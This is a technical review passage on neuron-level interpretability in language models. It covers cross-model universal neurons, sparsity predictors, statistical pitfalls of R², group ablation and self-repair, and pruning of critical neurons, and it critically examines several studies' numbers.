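In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared feed-forward neurons across different models rather than within one model. They ran 100 million tokens through each of five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random starting weights. For every neuron in the first model, they found the most highly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

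With so many candidates, some will correlate well by chance. So the researchers repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, and subtracted the best correlation they found there from the original one. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, had an average excess correlation above 0.5. The researchers call these neurons universal. In GPT-2 small the share was 4.2%. Most neurons therefore have no single close counterpart in another copy, though many neurons together might still predict them well.

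The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and many responded to one word or part of a word. Most non-universal neurons had activations distributed roughly like a bell curve, without the rare high peaks of a neuron that detects something specific. So the neurons that are easiest to predict from a single neuron in another model tend to be ones that researchers can explain. If the same is true within a model, a predictable but unexplained neuron is more likely to require a large group of neurons to predict.

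Gurnee and colleagues also found many near-duplicate neurons within a single model, including 105 that respond to the start of a text. Few of them had nearly identical weights. The researchers thought this favoured two explanations: the duplicates may agree on common inputs and differ on rarer ones, or each may make different errors, so that their combined output is more accurate than any single neuron's. In either case, the small part of a neuron's activation that its duplicates don't predict can be useful to the model.

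### Predicting whether a neuron fires

Engineers have built many predictors for individual neurons in order to make models faster. In some models most neurons are exactly zero at any given token, and a program that knew which ones could skip their computation. *BitSparse* (2026) measured an average of 92.7% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses a squared ReLU. (ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.)

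Deja Vu (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds a small trained network to each layer to predict which attention heads and neurons the current token will need. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such predictors need their own training and can introduce errors. *SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training. It uses models with ReLU in place of SiLU, so a neuron is off whenever its entry of W_gate h is negative. To predict which neurons are off, it approximates W_gate using 256 directions instead of the full 4,096 and adjusts each neuron's threshold on sample text. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this takes about 9% of the multiplications needed to compute the gate exactly.

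Serbin and colleagues compared several predictors on that model. The table gives percentage scores for answering trivia questions (TriviaQA) and writing programs (HumanEval), and the average score across eight benchmarks.

| Predictor | TriviaQA | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full computation) | 62.9 | 17.7 | 38.9 |
| Deja Vu | 60.8 | 2.4 | 33.4 |
| Polar Sparsity (2025) | 62.9 | 6.1 | 35.5 |
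| PowerInfer (2024) | 61.1 | 15.9 | 37.9 |
| SVDP, 256 directions | 62.7 | 17.7 | 38.8 |

With Deja Vu, the model answered trivia questions almost as well as before but could barely program, so a few short-answer benchmarks would have missed most of the damage. The developers of one of the competing methods ran this comparison and trained the Deja Vu and Polar Sparsity predictors themselves, and the original teams might have got better results.

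Accuracy is a poor score for these predictors because, in Nemotron, a predictor that always guessed "off" would be right about 93% of the time. Serbin and colleagues instead report how well a predictor ranks active neurons above inactive ones, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When they set the thresholds, they weight each missed neuron by its squared activation times the squared length of its write direction. This weight equals the squared size of the change in the layer's output when the neuron is zeroed, as in the first row of the earlier table of ablations.

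*NeuroPrefetcher* (Dhar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) predicts much further ahead. The system runs Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on devices with too little memory to hold them, so it must predict early which neurons' weights to load. These models use SwiGLU, which rarely produces exact zeros, so the system treats small activations as zero. It groups the resulting on-off patterns into 512 typical patterns. After the first layer, a single network uses the token's embedding and a few other features from that layer to select patterns for all 31 later layers.

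The predictor picked the correct pattern in about 99% of cases. The share of active neurons it identified may have been lower, because the typical pattern is an approximation, and Dhar and colleagues attribute nearly all the loss of quality to that approximation. With 20 of the 32 layers computed in full, Mistral kept about 95% of its accuracy on a test of choosing plausible endings to short texts, and Llama kept about 92%. The 99% figure would be easier to interpret if we knew how often each layer's most common pattern occurs. Between 82 and 85% of the neurons in use at one token were still in use at the next, compared with the 38% expected by chance, so the patterns may be easy to guess.

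Perfectly predicting when a neuron fires may not predict its activation's value well. With ReLU, the activation is exactly zero when the neuron is off but can be any positive number when it is on, and the systems above still compute that number. Suppose a neuron fires on 10% of tokens, and its activation on those tokens has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Predicting 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise would give an R² of only 0.47. In a gated layer, the activation can also be negative. If the positive and negative values averaged to zero, knowing when the neuron fires would give an R² of 0.

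### Three ways a score can mislead

Neurons can predict each other just because they respond to the same token. Suppose two neurons fire only on the word "the", which makes up 5% of the text. When they fire, each has a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two vary independently. Their correlation is 0.91, so each predicts the other with an R² of 0.83, although neither helps predict how strongly the other responds to a given "the". Frequent tokens influence such scores most because they make up most of the sample.

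The subject of a text can have the same effect. *SelectInfer* (2026) cites earlier work in which activation patterns clustered by subject area. Two neurons that are both active in medical texts will correlate across a collection of texts on mixed subjects, even if they are uncorrelated within the medical texts.

When deleting a neuron and adjusting the others, the cause of a correlation doesn't matter as long as the correlation holds on new text. But the cause does matter when using a high R² as evidence that the neurons compute the same thing. A simple check is to compare the regression with a predictor that uses only the current token. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the share of a neuron's variance explained by a yes-or-no label, such as whether the token contains a digit, and the same calculation works for token identity.

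A few huge activations can also dominate R². Suppose a neuron has a variance of 1 on ordinary tokens but takes the value 100 on the first token of each text, and one token in a thousand is a first token. A predictor that only distinguishes first tokens from the rest gets an R² of 0.91.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in the residual stream while studying sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's activations from a small number of learned directions. In the middle layers of the models they tested, one direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of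 the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Excluding the first token, as recommended above for the ablation experiment, is not always enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Researchers who run a regression on neurons should therefore also report R² without the most extreme activations, at whatever token positions they occur.

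A regression with many inputs can fit noise. The 30,000 tokens in the study of attention heads are plenty for a few hundred inputs, but a Llama-sized feed-forward layer would supply 14,335 inputs. Even if none of them were related to the neuron, least squares would reach an R² of about 0.48 on 30,000 independent tokens, because 14,335 is 48% of 30,000. On new tokens, the fitted formula would do much worse than guessing the mean, with an R² of about −0.9 for normally distributed inputs. Neighbouring tokens in a text resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count. The test set should consist of whole documents not used in the fit, because holding out scattered tokens would leave their neighbours in the training data.

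### Prediction says nothing about use

A high R² on new documents, well above what token identity and extreme values can explain, would show that a neuron is predictable, but not whether the model uses it. Setting the neuron's write direction to zero would not change its R² from the other neurons in its layer, but the neuron could no longer affect the model's output. Making the write direction ten times longer would not change the R² either, but it might ruin the model. Finding out whether the model needs the neuron requires an ablation.

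## Ablating single neurons and groups of neurons

Removing one neuron from a language model usually changes the loss by too little to measure. Removing a hundred together often has a clear effect, and removing six well-chosen ones can change a prediction completely. The effect of removing a neuron alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate what it contributes alongside others. This matters most for predictable neurons, because other neurons carry much of the same information.

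Let e(1) and e(2) be the rise in loss from removing each of two neurons separately. The effect of removing both is

e(1, 2) = e(1) + e(2) + I

where I is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. For small changes to a well-trained model, the loss rises roughly with the square of the change in the output. Under that assumption, the sign of I depends on how the two neurons' contributions to the output are related. The table takes the cost of removing either neuron alone as one unit.

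| Contributions of the two neurons | Cost of removing both | I |
|---|---|---|
| Always identical | 4 | +2 |
| Uncorrelated | 2 | 0 |
| Always opposite | 0 | −2 |

If 100 neurons make identical contributions, removing all of them does 10,000 units of damage, although the damage from removing each one separately adds up to only 100. An experimenter who tests each neuron alone could therefore find no effect even though the group is important. A high R² does not determine which row of the table applies, because two neurons that predict each other perfectly can reinforce each other or cancel, depending on the sign of their correlation and on their write directions.

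### Effects too small to measure

Mishra removed neurons one at a time and in groups from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 250,880 feed-forward neurons, and measured the loss on its written reasoning about school maths problems. Removing the median neuron had a smaller effect than a disturbance the size of a rounding error. To check whether these small effects were consistent, Mishra scored the neurons on two separate halves of the text and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the halves agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

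| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

A single neuron's rank on one half of the text barely predicts its rank on the other half. (The figure for groups of three is further below zero than noise should produce across many groups, so the comparison may have included few groups.) Mishra concludes that importance becomes measurable at about 100 neurons. That threshold is specific to this experiment, since more text or higher numerical precision would make smaller effects detectable.

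The rank correlation across all neurons can also be low even if a few neurons have reliable effects. If 500 of the 250,880 neurons had large, repeatable effects and the rest had none, the correlation would still be close to zero. The model may roughly fit this pattern. When Mishra removed the highest-scoring 1% of neurons, about 2,500, the loss rose by 0.70 nats, which halves the typical probability of the right token. Removing random groups raised the loss by only 0.007 to 0.085 nats.

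### Do single-neuron effects cancel?

Mishra also removed 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's effect on the loss with the sum of its members' separate effects. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, although the separate effects summed to a decrease in all 50. The group's effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra attributes this to the effects of individual neurons canceling.

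The numbers do not fit that explanation well. If some removals helped and others hurt, their effects would largely offset each other when summed. Instead, the sum is about ten times as large as the effect of removing the whole group. If the neurons' outputs cancelled, removing one would hurt and removing the whole group would be almost harmless. In Mishra's data, removing one neuron seems to help slightly and removing the group hurts.

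A small error shared by all the measurements would produce this pattern. Each effect is the loss after the removal minus the loss of the intact model. Suppose the measured intact loss was 0.00002 nats too high, perhaps because the two computations rounded slightly differently. Each effect would then be too low by that amount. The sum of 100 single-neuron effects would be too low by 0.002 nats, but the effect of removing the group, which is measured once, would be too low by only 0.00002. Independent random errors would not produce the pattern, because they would make the sum negative in only about half of the groups. Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, a number format that stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so a shared error of this size is plausible.

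Mishra may also have estimated the single-neuron effects instead of measuring them. The paper describes removing neurons, but its list of limitations gives attribution patching as the method used for neurons. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss, which avoids running the model again for every neuron. This estimate ignores curvature, the part of the effect that grows with the square of the change. Curvature usually raises the loss, so the sum of the estimates could be negative even if the group's true effect were positive. In Mishra's check, the estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the effects of real ablations.

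Real interactions between neurons could also explain the result. A group of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, so an average interaction of about 0.0000005 nats per pair would turn a sum of −0.0024 nats into a group effect of +0.00025. But positive interactions suggest that the neurons make similar contributions, rather than cancelling each other out. Repeating the experiment with 32-bit numbers, which are far more precise, would help to decide between the explanations. So would adding up 100 sham measurements that disturb the model by a rounding error without removing any neurons. If the sham sum also comes to about −0.002 nats, the disagreement in sign is an artefact.

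### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The effect of ablating a group of neurons is much easier to measure on the tokens where that group matters. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* looked for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B. On each of ten million prompts, the researchers scored every neuron by the size of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting network into groups called communities.

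One community of neurons raises the probability of words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14, have a large combined effect. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing them at the last token changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99 nats, while zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

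The researchers then kept the six neurons, along with four others that score highly on many kinds of text, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in the same six layers. The median divergence was only 0.053 nats. When they zeroed the six as well, it rose to 3.15 nats, which was still less than when they zeroed the six alone. One possible reason is that some of the other neurons push the prediction the wrong way, and the six normally outweigh them.

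To see how the six work together, the researchers tested all 64 combinations on 100 prompts. In every test, they kept the other neurons in those layers at zero, except the four general-purpose ones.

| Removed from the six | Mean KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| The neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the neuron in layer 14 | 0.68 |
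| All except the neurons in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 performs most of the group's function when the other five are ablated, yet ablating it alone has almost no effect. The effects of ablating each of the six neurons separately add up to roughly 0.06 nats at most, while ablating all six together has an effect of 4.5 nats. The researchers call this "redundant voting", in which several neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions.

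Neurons can be interchangeable in this way even if they don't duplicate one another or adjust when one is removed. Suppose each of six neurons adds 2 to the log-odds that the next word starts with a vowel, and the rest of the model contributes −5. The total is 7, a probability of 99.9%.

| Neurons removed | Log-odds | Probability of a vowel | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 99.9% | 0 |
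| 1 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.004 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 6 | −5 | 0.7% | 5.0 |

Here the contributions to the log-odds add up exactly, and the redundancy appears only because a probability near 100% hardly changes when its log-odds fall a little. An experiment that measures only KL divergence can't distinguish this from duplication, so it would help to report the change in log-odds as well.

The six neurons are probably predictable from one another to some extent. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the study's tests, 99.7% ended in "an", and neurons that respond to the same token tend to predict each other. But the study does not report correlations between their activations, and the neurons have a clear function, so they are not an example of neurons that are predictable but unexplained.

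Other communities have much less redundancy. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In one prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing all seven changed the top prediction from "Delta" to "location". In the same kind of test as before, with nearly all other neurons in the community's layers set to zero, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37 nats. That neuron could be less critical in the intact model, where some of the other neurons might make up for its loss.

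These communities are also a selected sample, because the researchers ran the combination tests on prompts where removing the community had a large effect and keeping it preserved the prediction. They found a community that accounts for at least one layer's contribution in 10.3% of all held-out prompts. In a smaller comparison, the figure for randomly reshuffled communities was about 3%. So for most predictions, it remains unknown whether a small group of neurons is responsible.

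### Removing a direction that many units share

If many neurons write along one direction, an experimenter can remove that direction from the layer's output and leave the neurons in place. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared this with removing single units. The model has 125 million parameters and an unusual design. About three quarters of each feed-forward layer's parameter budget goes to ordinary neurons. The rest goes to units that compute two numbers between 0 and 1 from the layer's input,

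A = σ(w_a · x)  and  B = σ(w_b · x)

where σ is the logistic function, and that output the products AB and A(1 − B). Oskin reads these as "A and B" and "A and not B". A unit is thus a pair of outputs, and not a neuron in the sense used elsewhere in this report.

Oskin found a unit in the model's first layer that separates function words and punctuation from content words. Removing its output, or replacing B with its opposite, changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Oskin then removed the function-versus-content direction from the whole layer's output, which deletes that signal no matter which units produced it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. For a unit that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

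The ratios show that the directions matter more than random ones, but not how large the effect is. Ablating a random direction in this model's 768-dimensional residual stream may barely increase the loss. If the increase is 0.00001 nats, one 148 times as large is still only about 0.0015 nats.

Deleting whole blocks of units gives clearer evidence that they share work. Deleting all 384 logic units in the earliest layer raised the loss by 2.23 nats, or about 0.006 per unit, which is at least six times the effect of removing the unit for function words. Deleting the logic units from all 12 layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from deleting them one layer at a time sum to about 3.5 nats. Ordinary neurons also show these positive interactions, since deleting the same number of them in every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats.

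Oskin concludes that experimenters should ablate directions instead of units when a network is redundant. This works when they already know which direction to remove. Oskin got the directions from units with a readable function, but for an unexplained neuron the only direction to start from is its own write direction. Removing that direction from the layer's output would also delete what other neurons write along it, so the result would show the effect of the direction rather than the neuron.

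### Small sets of neurons with large effects

Some neurons have effects far larger than the smallest measurable effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models whether short factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the asserted fact, and they kept the pairs for which the model judged both statements correctly. They measured the margin between the model's average scores for the right and wrong answer words. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving one neuron in layer 18 the activation it has on the other statement in the pair reduced the margin, summed over both statements, from 7.78 to 3.67. In Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, changing two neurons in each model in the same way reduced the margin by 54 to 57%.

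Ahmad and colleagues say that these core neurons account for more than half of the models' decision. But the swap both removes the right signal and inserts the wrong one. If the margin responds in proportion, removing the signal alone would have about half the effect, or a little over a quarter of the decision. That would still be a very large effect for one or two neurons among hundreds of thousands.

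The experiments measured only this task, so it is unknown whether changing the core neurons also damages the models' other abilities. The core neurons are poor examples of useful neurons that resemble noise. Their output is quite easy to read as "true" or "false", and the researchers first noticed them because their activations separated true statements from false ones. Large effects are also the easiest to find, so published examples probably overrepresent neurons with a clear role.

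### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can hide the effect of an ablation. The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the output when all later components keep their original activations. The total effect is the change when they recompute their activations from their altered inputs, as they do in an ordinary ablation. Self-repair occurs when the total effect is smaller than the direct effect.

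Researchers first noticed this in attention heads. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks the right one of two names, and found that when they removed the heads that write the name, other heads wrote it more strongly. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair more systematically. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it, and concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause.

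The first mechanism is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its output. Suppose the stream has length 10 and ablating a component removes a part of length 6 that is perpendicular to the rest. The remaining length is 8, so normalisation makes everything else 25% larger. If what remains also favours the right token, its larger contribution offsets part of the loss. This should hardly matter for most single neurons, because removing a part of length 0.5 would enlarge the rest by only about 0.1%.

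In the second mechanism, neurons in late layers erase part of what an earlier component wrote. Suppose a head adds 10 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4, for a net gain of 6. Removing the head also removes the neuron's −4, so the head's direct effect is 10 but its total effect is only 6. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because removing the head stops the erasing.

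In both mechanisms, the model's weights stay the same and each later layer applies the same function to a different input, so the model does not need to detect damage.

### Standing counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, the components that seem to compensate for an ablation already oppose the later-ablated component in the intact model, in fixed proportion to its signal. They call these components counterweights. Ablation weakens the signal, so the counterweights oppose it less.

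A single ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on when something is missing. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the core neuron's signal in steps. Let m be the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements of a pair, and Δ its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. They set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

and call λ the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it does not distinguish the two statements, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the other statement.

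Ordinary ablations apply doses that the experimenter did not choose. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which takes it past its value on the false one. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal for "false". Zeroing therefore inserts a strong signal for "false" into both texts, which is an instance of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Setting the neuron to 2 would avoid this for this pair, but an average over many pairs may not match each pair's midpoint.

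At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later neuron supported the right answer. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where the core neuron's signal was the mirror image, and recorded how far the margin fell. A negative result means the neuron opposes the right answer. The table gives the results for one neuron from each model, summed over the true and false statements.

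| Neuron | Normal (λ = 1) | Swapped (λ = −1) | Far outside the normal range (λ = −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma, layer 38 | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen, layer 27 | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 |
| Mistral, layer 31 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

All four oppose the right answer in the intact model, as the theory predicts, but they support it strongly only at doses that reverse the core signal and make it several times larger. If the response is linear between the first two columns, all four would still oppose the right answer or be close to neutral at λ = 0, where the signal is absent. Removing the signal would therefore weaken their opposition without making them effective backups.

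The researchers tested whether the response really is a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is the later neuron's support for the right answer, "own" reflects information that it gets by other routes, and γ measures how it responds to the core. A counterweight has a negative γ. They fitted the line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the results at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of each component's range, and the R² of the predictions was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were neurons and directions inside attention heads or feed-forward layers. Fifty-two were counterweights, and the other 16 passed the core's signal on with the same sign.

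The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for components in general, because the researchers tested only those that write words related to truth or falsity. We should also expect a straight line when the change is small, since any smooth function looks straight over a short enough range. But the result is evidence against a backup that stays inactive until the signal is gone.

The magnitude of γ tended to be larger for components whose input weights aligned better with the core neuron's write direction, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This is only a partial check, because alignment correlated about as well with a component's effect in the intact model. Alignment may therefore identify components that matter to the verdict for any reason.

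Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in versions of the models without instruction training. They also tested GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Those heads include some that Wang and colleagues had identified as backups.

In the instruction-trained Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, the counterweights restored between 6 and 11% of the margin lost by changing the core. In the versions without instruction training, they restored 11 to 27%. Most of the damage therefore remained, and these experiments do not show that counterweights account for all the self-repair that earlier studies measured.

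The researchers also calculated that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the later components' contributions. But swapping one natural activation for another does not necessarily shrink the residual stream. Deleting a head or a layer often does, so normalisation could matter much more in the deletion experiments that Rushing and Nanda studied.

If counterweights are always active, an ablation does not underestimate a neuron's net contribution. In the example of the head that adds 10 and the neuron that subtracts 4, the intact model gains 6 from having the head, which is the effect measured by ablating it. The head writes 10 before anything reacts to it. Both measures are legitimate, and a study should state which one it gives.

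Counterweights also suggest how a predictable neuron could be useful while seeming harmful. A neuron that activates in fixed proportion to a core neuron is partly predictable from it, and removing it widens the margin on the questions in these tests. But the researchers tested only questions that the model had answered correctly, where anything that lowers its confidence looks harmful. On questions that the model gets wrong, the same neuron might reduce the loss. Measuring the loss on both kinds of question would show whether counterweights improve performance overall.

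### What an ablation result can establish

When removing a neuron has no measurable effect, the experiment sets an upper limit on the neuron's importance for the texts and replacement value used. Effects below that limit could still add up across a layer. A Llama-3.1-8B layer has 14,336 neurons, so if removing each one raised the loss by just under 0.0001 nats, removing all of them would raise it by about 1.4 nats without any interaction between neurons. With positive interactions, the increase could be much larger.

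A null result also doesn't show why nothing changed. Other neurons may already have been making the same contribution, later components may have offset the loss (self-repair), or perhaps no later component responds to the neuron's write direction. Freezing the later components at their original activations tests for self-repair. If the output changes when they are frozen but not when they recompute, they are compensating for the ablation.

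If removing a neuron raises the loss, the model depends on that neuron under the conditions of the experiment. The neuron may still carry no unique information, because the damage can come from a missing constant, a misleading replacement value, or variation that the intact layer would have cancelled. Picking out the neurons with the largest measured effects can also exaggerate those effects. Among 250,000 neurons that do nothing, the largest measured effect will probably be more than four standard deviations above zero through noise alone, so the effect of a neuron chosen this way should be measured again on new text.

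When removing a predictable neuron has no measurable effect, the most informative next test is to remove it together with the neurons that best predict it. The experimenter should compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, and with the effects of removing random groups of the same size. A joint effect much larger than the sum would suggest that the neurons make similar contributions, and a much smaller one would suggest that they cancel. The sum is meaningful only if the separate effects are large enough to measure, so the test needs texts on which they are, such as prompts ending in "an" for the six neurons in Llama.

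## Pruning many neurons at once

Ablating one neuron leaves in place any other neurons that carry the same information. Pruning permanently deletes many neurons to make a model smaller, so it can show whether neurons that are dispensable individually are also dispensable as a group. Testing every group is impractical, since a layer of 14,336 neurons contains over 100 million pairs. A pruning experiment instead ranks neurons by estimated importance, deletes the lowest-ranked ones and measures the loss.

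The meaning of a pruning result depends on whether and how the experimenter changes the remaining weights. If they stay fixed, the experiment tests whether the trained model performs well without the pruned neurons. If the experimenter adjusts the remaining write directions to reproduce the pruned neurons' output, the experiment tests how much of that output the other neurons could supply. Retraining the whole model tests a weaker claim, because the model can then learn new ways to do the task.

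### Estimating the importance of every neuron

Cherilyn and Safaai pruned neurons from Llama-3.1-8B and left the remaining weights unchanged. The model has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, too many to ablate one at a time, so they estimated every neuron's importance from one pass through about 33,000 tokens.

Let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output y. The product sᵢ = vᵢ · d is then the rate at which the loss changes as neuron i's activation changes. For a small change δ in the output, a standard estimate of the rise in loss is

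½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction. F is expensive to compute, so Cherilyn and Safaai use a common shortcut and put ddᵀ in its place at each token. Zeroing neuron i makes δ equal to −uᵢvᵢ. Substituting this and averaging over tokens gives their loss proxy:

LPᵢ = ½ E[uᵢ²(vᵢ · d)²] = ½ E[(uᵢsᵢ)²]

Attribution patching uses −uᵢsᵢ to estimate how zeroing the neuron would change the loss at one token, then averages this estimate over tokens. LP is half the average of its square. If the estimate is +0.1 nats on half of the tokens and −0.1 on the other half, the average is zero, but LP is 0.005. LP is therefore closer to measuring how much the neuron affects the predictions than how much it improves them. With the exact Fisher matrix, ½ δᵀFδ approximates the KL divergence.

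LP also scores each neuron as if it were the only one removed, so it ignores interactions between neurons. The pruning experiment tests whether neurons with low individual scores are also dispensable as a group.

### The critical one percent

In the median layer, the 1% of neurons with the highest LP (143 neurons) accounted for 58.7% of the layer's total LP. The share ranged from 33.0% to 86.1% across layers. Cherilyn and Safaai call these neurons supernodes. The median share was between 50.8% and 71.7% in four other models of similar size. In one of them, OLMo-2-7B, the median share rose from 18.6% early in training to 71.7% at the end.

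Part of this concentration comes from squaring, which gives most of the weight to rare large values. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% accounted for 40.2% of the total for LP but only 4.9% for the average unsquared size of uᵢsᵢ.

Most of the critical neurons are not among those with the largest activations. The top 1% of neurons by LP and the top 1% by mean squared activation had a Jaccard overlap (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) of 5.4%. With 143 neurons in each set, this means they shared about 15, whereas chance would give one or two. The length of a neuron's write direction had almost no rank correlation with its LP.

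Deleting half of the neurons, lowest LP first, raised perplexity from 6.2 to 55.8. When Cherilyn and Safaai deleted the same number but included the critical neurons, perplexity rose above 800,000. Setting the critical neurons to their mean activations was also very damaging, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The model's performance therefore depends on variation in the critical neurons' activations, whereas the neurons in Yavuz's experiment supplied a constant. But Cherilyn and Safaai did not try replacing the activations with predicted values or adjusting the weights, so we don't know whether other neurons could have supplied that variation.

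The perplexity after pruning must depend on which other neurons a method deletes, and not only on how many critical neurons it deletes. RIA, which scores neurons by their weights and activations, deleted 15.5% of the critical neurons and gave a perplexity of 109.7. Ranking neurons by activation size deleted more of the critical neurons, 19.6%, but gave a lower perplexity of 65.5.

Even deleting the lowest-scoring half raised the loss by 2.2 nats, so neurons that each had little estimated importance were important together. The increase averages only about 0.00001 nats for each of the 229,000 deleted neurons. The damage could therefore be a sum of effects too small to measure individually, or it could come from deleting neurons that had compensated for one another.

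The set of critical neurons also changed with the text used to compute LP. Cherilyn and Safaai compared Wikipedia articles, general web text, code and scientific papers, and found an average Jaccard overlap of about 6% between the critical sets, which means that two sets of 143 neurons share about 16. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what each kind of text requires, and some may be noise, because a few tokens with extreme values can dominate an average of squares. Comparing two samples of the same kind of text would separate these explanations.

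### Neurons that read from the critical ones

The study comes closest to testing predictable neurons when it examines neurons in the next layer that take input from the critical neurons. To find them, Cherilyn and Safaai summed the absolute values of the critical neurons' write directions and took the 256 residual-stream coordinates with the largest totals. They then scored each neuron in the next layer by the share of its input weights on those coordinates. They call the top 10%, about 1,430 neurons per layer, the read halo.

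If these readers repeat the same signal, their activations should be correlated. The average absolute correlation between two readers was 1.06 times that between random non-readers, and 1.21 times in late layers. These differences are small. For example, if the average were 0.10 among non-readers, it would be 0.106 among readers, so one reader would typically explain about 1.1% of another's variance instead of 1.0%. Many readers together could predict a neuron much better than one can, but the study measured only pairs.

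A second test zeroed the 256 coordinates at the next layer's input. The readers' activations changed 1.94 times as much as those of random neurons, and 2.80 times as much in late layers. This confirms that the readers depend on those coordinates, though that is expected because they were chosen for their large weights on them.

Cherilyn and Safaai then changed the order of pruning. In one version, they multiplied each neuron's LP by a factor that fell from 1 for the weakest reader to 0.1 for the strongest, which moved strong readers earlier in the pruning order. In another, they ranked neurons by LP as usual but did not prune the strongest tenth of the readers, or about 1% of all neurons. They kept the critical neurons throughout. The table gives the perplexities.

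| Neurons deleted | Lowest LP first | Readers moved forward | Strongest readers protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.94 | 24.50 | 24.95 |
| 70% | 629 | 1,221 | 423 |

At 50%, the order made almost no difference. At 60%, all three versions gave about the same perplexity. At 70%, moving the readers forward raised the loss by a further 0.66 nats, and protecting the strongest ones lowered it by 0.40 nats.

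Cherilyn and Safaai conclude that the readers are partly redundant. Each repeats some of the critical neurons' signal, so the model can lose many readers as long as enough other neurons remain. Once pruning has removed that spare capacity, the model's performance depends on the remaining readers. The six neurons that raise the probability of a word starting with a vowel behaved similarly.

The results are consistent with this reading but don't establish it. The improvement at 50% is only 0.02 nats, whereas doubling the text used to compute the scores changed the loss by 0.14 nats in a related test. The result is therefore evidence of no harm, but not of a real improvement.

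The sudden change between 60% and 70% may also come from Cherilyn and Safaai's rule that no layer could lose more than 70% of its neurons. At an overall target of 50% or 60%, the method could prune sensitive layers less and others more. At 70%, every layer had to lose the full 70%, so some of the damage may come from layers that were pruned less at the lower targets.

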